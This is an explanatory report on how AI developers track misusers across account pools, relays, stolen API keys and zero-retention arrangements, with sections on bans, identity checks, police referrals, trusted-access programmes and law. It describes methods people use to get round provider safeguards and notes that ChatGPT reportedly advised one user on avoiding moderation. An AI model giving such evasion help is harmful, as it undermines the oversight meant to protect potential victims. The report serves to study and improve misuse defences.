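Account monitoring tracks accounts, though it is supposed to let a developer follow a few dangerous people individually. A person or company may control thousands of accounts, and many people may send requests through the same account. In either case, the developer has to work out who sent which requests before it can judge anyone's behaviour over time.

Splitting work over many accounts leaves too little evidence in each one, while sharing an account mixes evidence about different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twelve people each send 1,000 requests through one account, and 50 of one person's requests are suspicious. That person's violation rate is 5 percent, but the account's is only about 0.4 percent. But a running score adds up everyone's flags, so if all twelve set off an occasional false alarm, the account may reach the threshold for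 review even though none of them would have reached it alone.

A relay that sells access through a large pool of accounts can cause both problems at once. If one customer sends 200 requests and the relay assigns each at random to one of 5,000 accounts, about 192 will go to accounts that receive no other request from that customer. A monitor that treats each account separately then has almost no history of the customer to work with.

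### Thousands of accounts behind one organisation

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that state-backed hackers and criminals were using pools of accounts to get large amounts of anonymous access to the best AI models. Some tried to use software that automatically registers accounts and passes sign-up checks. A China-linked group that mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia used software that combines accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Pooling lets users share costs and take advantage of free trials, and a ban has little effect if they have another account ready.

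The largest account pools that Anthropic has described served Chinese AI companies that wanted Claude's answers as training data. Anthropic says Alibaba used two main pools. The first contained nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

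| Company | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in a day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

These averages are rough, since some accounts were probably much busier than others. Still, a developer might notice an account that sends 860 requests a day, while a light user might send six. The evidence against Moonshot came from what the accounts had in common.

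An individual can do the same thing on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used a few ChatGPT accounts and hid their origin behind proxies, computers that pass on someone else's internet traffic. The developer kept improving the same code across conversations. Someone who continues an old project from a new account leaves evidence linking the two accounts.

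People also keep several accounts for ordinary reasons. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small freelance team that it believes had ties to a regional Russian university. The team was developing software that would let drones choose targets and detonate without a human decision. It used one account for this and the other eight only for ordinary freelance work. A reviewer who checked the accounts separately would have taken those eight for legitimate customers with no connection to the drone software.

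### One account with a dozen customers

The request for the orthopoxvirus grant application, which Claude Opus 5 drafted in about an hour, came through a relay. The relay's operator had opened the account shortly before with a randomly generated email address and connected through US servers that hid the traffic's origin. Within days, more than a dozen unrelated customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through the account.

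Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies also used by a banned account farm, a business that creates accounts in bulk. This evidence led to the operator, but the applicant was only one of the operator's customers. The best clues to the applicant's identity were in the application, which described planned work with live viruses at a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. Banning the account would cut off every customer, whatever they had been doing, but each could then find another relay.

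Ordinary customers' requests can also hide misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed requests from AI companies collecting training material with those of unrelated customers, which made the collection harder to detect.

Some people whose requests reach Claude don't know they are using it. Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and showed them the answers as if they came from Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with China's military, uploaded surveillance records of one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, also forwarded some of its users' requests, including those of engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force.

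The argument about who remains after hardening doesn't apply well to these users. They hadn't chosen Claude, got past its safeguards or hidden from Anthropic, because Moonshot and DeepSeek had dealt with the access restrictions for them. Their presence on Claude is therefore not evidence that they were determined or careful to avoid detection.

### Stolen keys

Businesses usually connect their software to an AI model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer and is used to bill its account. Anyone who steals the key can send requests as that customer. Anthropic points out that the thief can sell the computing power, which is charged to the key's owner, and can also hide, because the activity appears to come from the owner.

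Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from several of the organisations they broke into and used one key for about three weeks to attack other targets, including a French retail chain. The criminals who attacked about 30 AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model also switched to a victim's keys as soon as they had them. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed its traffic with that of the keys' real owners. In all these cases, the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic's systems.

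A stolen key is harder to judge than a newly registered account because its owner may have years of legitimate use and a valid payment method. The attack is only part of the account's activity, and may be a small part if the owner is a large company. The developer needs to notice a change from the owner's usual behaviour, then stop the thief without treating the owner as a criminal. An identity check wouldn't help, since the real owner would pass.

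The trade in stolen access also supplies relays. Criminals sell keys and login details to brokers, who pass them on to resellers, who use them until they stop working. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also used its software to steal the customers' own Anthropic login details, which it sold to other resellers. An attack by a stranger could therefore appear to come from one of these customers.

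### What disappears when a provider keeps no data

Under zero data retention, classifiers can still check a request when it arrives, but investigators can't return to it later or link it to requests from other accounts or other weeks.

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI executive gave an example of what this can hide. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security professional might ask either question. Together they may point to a planned attack, but only someone who still has a record of the first conversation can connect them.

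Anthropic expected its 30-day retention rule for Fable and Mythos to be unpopular with businesses. The rule also left a gap, because customers who qualified for zero data retention could keep using older models under their existing arrangements.

In September, Anthropic relaxed the rule by announcing the system that stores conversations in the customer's own cloud account. Until that system was ready, eligible customers got zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which removed the record that Anthropic had called essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* noted that the change came less than three months after the models' launch.

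OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the conversation. The customer can store the data or hold the encryption keys. Because the signal goes to OpenAI, it could expose a customer that is secretly running a relay, whereas Anthropic's flags would go to the relay's operator. But without the text, OpenAI may not be able to tell which of the relay's users caused the signal.

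The virology platform's users kept their access to Claude through zero-data-retention arrangements. Monitoring therefore includes checking who qualifies for such an arrangement and whether the customer resells access.

### What happened on Twitter and Google

Social media and email companies faced a trade in fake accounts long before AI companies did. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues followed 27 sellers of Twitter accounts for ten months. With Twitter's permission, they bought about 121,000 accounts at a median price of four cents each. Sellers filled 70 percent of the orders within a day.

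The sellers used internet addresses in 164 countries and typically stored accounts for about a month before selling them. Checks at registration raised their costs but didn't stop them. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, and those without one cost $30. Twitter mainly looked for accounts that had started sending spam, so it caught only 8 percent of the purchased accounts that stayed inactive.

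Thomas and colleagues found that accounts created in bulk shared other traits, such as username patterns and how quickly software had filled in the registration form. They built a detector from the purchased accounts and applied it to a year of registrations, which identified several million more. Twitter then suspended an estimated 95 percent of the sellers' accounts. Judging by the appeals, about 6 in every 100,000 suspended accounts belonged to legitimate users, though this estimate leaves out anyone who never appealed.

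The effect on the market was large but brief. Of the 14,067 accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90 percent no longer worked. Of the 6,879 they bought two weeks later, 54 percent didn't work. Sellers barely changed their prices, but for a buyer who paid four cents per account and got no replacements, each working account would have cost 40 cents just after the suspensions and about nine cents two weeks later. The detector had analyzed past registrations, which sellers could no longer change, and Thomas and colleagues didn't expect it to stay accurate once sellers adapted.

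Google required some users to confirm a phone number, which made accounts more expensive. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues found in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014) that these accounts sold for $85 to $500 per thousand. The price fell by 30 to 40 percent when sellers found a cheap supply of internet phone numbers. Google then blocked some of these numbers and limited how often people could use others, and the price returned to its earlier level.

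About three months later, the researchers could still buy phone-verified accounts. The share that depended on the most heavily abused phone carrier had fallen from 80 to 12 percent, partly because sellers had found other internet phone services. Google couldn't block every carrier that sellers used without shutting out legitimate users, who made up 91 to 99 percent of users at each of the most abused carriers except the internet phone provider.

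The researchers recommend buying accounts to learn how sellers work, and watching account prices for early signs that a defence is failing. AI companies could do the same with relay access. If the price of access to a model fell after a company added a new check, the check would probably not be making resale harder.

The market still exists, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of the price of passing a text-message check with someone else's phone number. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. With one large provider, only 21 percent of attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts worked, compared with more than 90 percent with another.

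At those prices, a hundred verifications would cost about $26 in the United States or $493 in Japan. The full cost could be considerably higher, because access to a leading AI model may also require a paid plan. A casual misuser might give up if every ban meant buying another account. But even the Japanese price is small for Clymer and colleagues' novice, who has up to $30,000. Someone who steals a working key can avoid these costs.

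### Finding the organisation behind the accounts

Alibaba's switch to a second pool shows the weakness of banning accounts one at a time. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and then act against them together. It looks for irregular activity and for technical details sent with requests (metadata) that connect accounts to the same proxy service. Google also recommends that AI companies analyse network data linked to services that combine accounts.

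In the campaigns Anthropic described in February, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used request metadata to trace the activity to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the connection harder to find, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior employees. The timing of a third campaign matched the published product plans of MiniMax, another Chinese AI company. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was under way, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

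These methods suit large organisations, which have employees, regular schedules and products that outsiders can compare with the traffic. One careful person with ten accounts leaves fewer links between them. Sellers can also give unrelated customers the same payment details or proxies, so a shared payment card may identify the seller without showing that the customers work together. When Anthropic investigated Alibaba's accounts, it found that some also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

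Identifying the organisations did not stop them either. All three companies named in February appeared again in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in the first report and more than 23 million, made between May and July, in the September one. For DeepSeek, it reported about 150,000 exchanges the first time and more than 12 million, made in two weeks of July, the second. These figures show that both companies still had extensive access after Anthropic had publicly identified them. They are not an exact measure of growth, because the reports cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at finding the traffic.

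Identity checks try to directly connect an account to a person. Anthropic can require one when it finds signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most ordinary users the trouble. Anthropic has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people running fraudulent accounts often exploited those routes.

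A determined criminal may be able to pass an identity check. The group that attacked the 30 AI companies had also automated the process of passing identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and had taken over sessions that real people had verified. Passing a check doesn't show who will use the account afterwards, because a relay operator can give a genuine name and then sell access to strangers.

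AI companies can also compare evidence. In some of the February cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services, which helped Anthropic identify them. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and OpenAI shared indicators with industry partners in the Russian-speaking malware case. Sharing indicators helps most when the operator keeps the same servers or payment methods. If the operator replaces them, the indicators can go out of date, though a description of how the operation works may stay useful for longer.

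### Does using a relay give a misuser away?

Relay use could help investigators if determined misusers use relays more often than other people do. In the earlier example of an invented service with 10 million accounts, 80 determined misusers remain after hardening. If 100,000 of the accounts belong to relays and 40 of the determined misusers each use a different one, then one relay account in 2,500 is used by a determined misuser, compared with one account in 125,000 across the whole service.

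If the monitor flags half of those 40 accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other relay accounts, reviewers will read about six accounts for each determined misuser they find, compared with 251 across the whole service. Both figures exclude casual misusers. This gain is much larger than the one the developer got from driving off casual misusers in the earlier example.

But the calculation holds only if the monitor works as well on a relay as elsewhere. If mixed histories reduce its detection rate from 50 to 5 percent, reviewers will read 51 accounts for each determined misuser they find, and they will find only two of the 40. Relays could therefore make determined misusers easier to find as a group but harder to identify individually.

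The concentration of misusers on relays is unknown, and much of the demand seems ordinary. Some customers want a discount, and others live where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic says state-linked researchers in such places routinely use relays, but most of the projects it found in its 30-day search were ordinary civilian science. Relay use is good evidence that someone has broken the provider's access rules, but weak evidence that a particular customer intends harm.

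The signal also misses misusers who steal a legitimate company's key or use ordinary accounts in their own names. If a developer became very good at finding relays, careful misusers would have more reason to choose one of those routes. The remaining relay users might then be less dangerous than before.

A developer can ban a relay account for breaking its rules without finding out what any customer was doing. That is quick, but it doesn't identify the dangerous customer, who can buy access elsewhere. To follow that person, investigators would have to group requests by project instead of by account. They could link requests that involve the same code, experiment or target, even after the customer changes accounts. Anthropic's search for research projects worked somewhat like this. The method needs stored conversations and something distinctive to look for. A grant application about orthopoxvirus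 genes is distinctive, but a phishing email in a relay's mixed traffic may look like ordinary office mail.

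## What acting on individual accounts achieves and costs

Once investigators have linked suspicious requests to a person, they can warn the person, ban them, check their identity, keep watching, tell other companies or call the police. Stronger responses need better evidence because a mistake does more damage.

### Warnings and bans

A company can issue a warning on little evidence, because a mistaken one does almost no harm to an innocent user. On Pornhub, most sessions that triggered one warning never triggered a second. But a determined misuser learns from a warning that the company has noticed them, and perhaps which request gave them away.

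Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), an article on an AI news site, describes measures OpenAI announced in October that fall between a warning and a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the user's account if this keeps happening. ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs, which OpenAI hasn't defined. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. A parent may know whether a threat is serious, which is hard to judge from text alone.

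A ban requires a finding that the user broke the rules. According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, the company also considers how serious the violation was and whether the user has a history of violations. Users can appeal, but OpenAI says only that it "may" tell them the reasons for a ban, and a ban is hard to contest without knowing the reasons. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, which suggests that wrongful bans do happen.

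A ban takes effect at once, but the company can then no longer see what the person does, unless they return and the company recognises them. Some banned users do return. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI used the word "recidivism" for a probable Russian influence operation. The operator of the virology platform regained access to Claude within days, and Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

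These cases don't show how often banned people come back. An AI company could count how many return within three months, but the result would depend on how well it recognises them. If 40 percent come back and the company recognises half of those, it will record a return rate of 20 percent. If it later learns to recognise three-quarters, the recorded rate will rise to 30 percent even though the true rate is still 40 percent.

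### Identity checks, quiet observation and sharing

An identity check makes it harder for a banned person to return, because they need someone else's documents or a verified account. But it also requires the company or a contractor to handle passports and photographs of people, most of whom are innocent.

Quiet observation means leaving an account open and recording what its user does. It requires stored conversations and skilled staff, and it can reveal accomplices, targets and other accounts that a ban would hide. Anthropic seems to have learned a lot this way about how the virology platform's operator rebuilt the service after the first bans. After banning the student hacking team in Changsha, Anthropic also added monitoring for related activity.

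Watching an account is dangerous when the harm could come suddenly. If someone has a 1 percent chance of carrying out an attack in any given week, and the company watches for eight weeks, there is about an 8 percent chance that the attack happens before the company acts. Watching is therefore better suited to slow misuse, such as an influence operation with no audience yet, than to threats of violence. A company can reduce the risk by giving the person a stricter model while it investigates, as OpenAI does with accounts it considers higher risk.

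Sharing information with other companies can help when a banned user moves to another model. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, argues for a central system that alerts other developers. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it. A shared list of banned people would also spread mistakes. Someone wrongly banned by one company could lose access to every major model and have to appeal to each company separately.

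### Referrals to the police

Police can visit a person, search a home and speak to a possible victim, none of which an AI company can do. To refer someone, the company needs enough information to identify them and must judge that the danger is real. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but it hasn't said how many led to an arrest or turned out to be mistaken.

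One OpenAI referral to the FBI led to a guilty plea. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article based on USA Today's reporting, describes the case of a 25-year-old Florida man. In March he began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. He went on to threaten to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read them saw signs of rehearsal and planning.

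Police then visited the woman, who had saved many screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. They arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation under a deal that spared him prison and a felony conviction. The chats led police to a possible victim with her own evidence, so the case didn't depend only on what he had typed to ChatGPT.

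Another Florida case seems more ambiguous. In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) describes the arrest of a woman who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged her chats, an employee read them and the company alerted the police. She is charged with making a written threat, a felony. According to the sheriff, she admitted using Claude like a "diary", and Wilkins mentions no weapon or other preparation. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that the account comes from an arrest report and that Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

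Companies report child sexual abuse material far more often than threats. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of its police referrals later in the year. US law requires the abuse reports, and software can match an uploaded image to a known one, but no similar check can establish whether a person means a threat.

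### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar about eight months before she committed one of Canada's worst mass shootings. According to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and died by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 injured.

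In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged her account for conversations describing scenarios of gun violence. Human reviewers read the material, and the company banned the account. Staff also discussed calling the police, but OpenAI's threshold for doing so was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) writes that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Seek Your Sounds reported that OpenAI also tries to avoid referring people too readily because a visit from the police can be distressing.

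How OpenAI reached that decision is disputed. British Columbia, which sued the company in September, alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this allegation on what whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal.

After the ban, she got back onto ChatGPT by opening a second account. OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who return, but discovered the account only after her name became public. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, writes that she used "various accounts" after the ban.

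OpenAI gave more detail in December, when it asked US courts to dismiss the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's claim that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. After several cautious answers, she wrote that she disliked the recent updates and would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. OpenAI chose these facts for its own defence. The magazine Mother Jones found that ChatGPT had also advised her on avoiding the company's moderation.

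If OpenAI's account is right, stronger safeguards reduced her use of the model. But she remained dangerous, and OpenAI had far fewer new messages to judge the danger by. If she switched to another company's model, that company may have known nothing about the ban.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI had begun changing its referral rules in the months before the letter. Reviewers can now refer someone even if their chats don't mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the minister said OpenAI would also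 recheck old cases, but the company didn't confirm this to BetaKit.

A referral might not have prevented the attack. Police would have received chats about gun violence eight months in advance, and their options would have depended on what else they knew or could find out.

### Whether skill should decide who gets attention

Nothing OpenAI has described about the Tumbler Ridge case required technical skill. Van Rootselaar was persistent, and most people can open another account. A monitor that ranked users by sophistication would have ranked her far below an ordinary security researcher.

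A better ranking would estimate how much harm a particular response could prevent:

Harm prevented = chance that the person acts × harm if they do × share of that harm the response prevents

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled hacker has a 10 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, and that a ban would prevent a fifth of that harm. The ban would prevent 2 units on average. Suppose also that someone who threatens violence has a 1 percent chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. If a ban would prevent 5 percent of that harm and a police referral would prevent half, the ban would prevent 0.5 units on average and the referral would prevent 5.

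Skill affects this formula only through its three terms. It can increase the harm a hacker does and help the hacker return after a ban, but it matters much less for someone with a gun. The formula also leaves out the harm to people who would never have acted, who in this example are 99 of every 100 people the company would refer. Skill is therefore more useful for choosing a response than for choosing whom to examine. A ban may be enough to stop a clumsy scammer, but with a capable group, the company may first need to trace all the group's accounts.

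Skill is also common among innocent people who ask about hacking. In trusted access programmes, it counts in their favour.

### Vetting people who need restricted capabilities

Trusted access reduces the need to find a few bad users among millions, because people must show who they are and what they do before they get a restricted capability. Anthropic came to favour this approach for advanced biology after the cases of the two toxin researchers. However, the *Cyber Verification Program* described on its support site covers only security work, and Anthropic's biology safeguards still apply to everyone in it.

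| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

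Individuals need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires background checks and evidence of real security work. For example, a small testing firm without a major accreditation must be at least a year old, have two certified testers, and provide either a recent report or a client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

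All three tiers include Mythos, Fable's restricted counterpart. Since October, even an independent researcher with Defense Access has been able to use it. The tier determines how far Anthropic relaxes the hacking safeguards. In every tier, Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything with a stated malicious purpose, and can withdraw access if it sees a violation.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, launched in May and gained two tiers in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Adults and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals for defensive work on some models. Daybreak Red covers advanced security tests and is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions. The most recent general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards under Blue. Even Red customers need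 separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

Both companies restrict customers from passing their access on to others, a practice that could let unvetted people use the model through a vetted account. Anthropic may approve a security firm to use Claude for clients as a managed service, which means the firm's staff must operate the model and review the work before the client receives it.

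Vetting also makes enforcement easier, because the company knows who its users are, has fewer of them to monitor and can more easily stop a banned person from returning. Someone who keeps trying to get around the blocks without applying to be vetted may also look more suspicious, although some honest people can't qualify or don't want to hand over their documents.

But a real identity and a record of useful work don't prove good intentions. One criminal in Anthropic's September report broke into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting software flaws to them. Defense Access is meant partly for researchers who earn such rewards. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its vetting measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

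### Stolen trusted accounts and rejected researchers

Vetted accounts appeal to thieves because they have weaker safeguards. Anthropic has found criminal groups trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes.

Defense Access requires organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days. Suspected ShinyHunters members used one stolen key for three weeks, which this rule would have cut short. But in another attack, they took only about three hours to get from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems. Defense Access will ban long-lived keys from December 15, and Anthropic recommends a system that issues temporary credentials instead.

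OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to sign in with a physical security key, a device that holds a secret nobody can copy. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Members who don't comply return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. These keys protect against stolen passwords and fake sign-in pages, but malware on a computer that is already signed in may still steal the session. Anthropic found fake AI tools that sent each new session on the victim's computer to the thieves. OpenAI's highest tier requires managed devices with malware protection.

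Strict checks also shut out legitimate researchers. In the OpenAI forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company complained that OpenAI had rejected their application even though they had passed the identity check. Anthropic had approved the researcher immediately, and OpenAI's support staff could not escalate the case.

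One complaint is little evidence of how often this happens, but OpenAI has admitted an error in its verification process. It removed the affected Daybreak Blue users' access and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Support staff can't overturn a rejection or explain the checks behind it. A researcher in this position may abandon the work or switch to an open model, where OpenAI can't monitor their use.

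### What the law allows and requires

In March 2025, de Mello Barreto wrote that US law gave AI companies considerable freedom to monitor their users but no clear general duty to report them. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts access to people's communications, with exceptions for consent and for running or protecting a service. A company may also tell the police if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

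The duty to report child sexual abuse material is an exception. Companies must report what they find but don't have to look for it. Courts have accepted this arrangement partly because the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government, not by a private company acting on its own. De Mello Barreto warns that a similar rule for AI misuse could backfire, since a company that has to report whatever it finds may choose not to look.

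The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could settle whether a company has a duty to warn. Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. OpenAI replies that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

The privacy of stored chats is also uncertain. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On December 3, a federal judge rejected a request to seal the chats entirely. The judge found that OpenAI hadn't shown the Stored Communications Act, a law on the disclosure of stored messages, applied to ChatGPT. The order concerned only what the public could see in these cases, so it doesn't establish what protection other users' chats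 have.

Conversations kept for investigators are also available to governments. According to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, the company received 75 requests for the content of users' data in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62. In the first half of 2026, it received 146. Anthropic normally requires data retention for everyone in its Cyber Verification Program, though some organisations are exempt.

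### The arguments for and against closer monitoring

De Mello Barreto argues that governments "should not shy away from carefully designed oversight" when misuse could be catastrophic, as with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. De Mello Barreto proposes modeling this oversight on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records and report large transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records.

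AI conversations can be much more intimate than bank records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended constitutional protection to records of where a person's phone had been, even though a phone company held them. Later courts have considered how revealing such data is, how much it covers and whether people can avoid its collection. De Mello Barreto concludes that, by these standards, a law requiring companies to monitor everyone might be unconstitutional.

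The commentary therefore suggests that software should scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, and that companies should delete records after a set time unless a warrant requires them to be kept. Police could not use the data for other crimes, independent boards would check for overreach, and users could sue over improper access. The proposal would probably not have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because it concerns weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks.

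In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) accepts that reporting the Tumbler Ridge account would have been better in hindsight. But he argues on civil-liberties grounds that holding companies liable for failing to report private conversations would result in "undermining privacy and effectively encouraging heightened corporate surveillance". The same standard would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage, and a low threshold for reporting could expose innocent people to police investigations "or worse".

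Geist would instead judge a company by whether it had a sound process and followed it. Companies would have to publish their rules for referring users to the police, along with yearly totals, and governments could set a common standard if those rules proved too strict. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027, with relevant data and anonymised examples. To settle the disagreement, readers would need more than the number of referrals, including how often police found a real danger, how often they visited someone who posed none, and how many people OpenAI considered referring but didn't.
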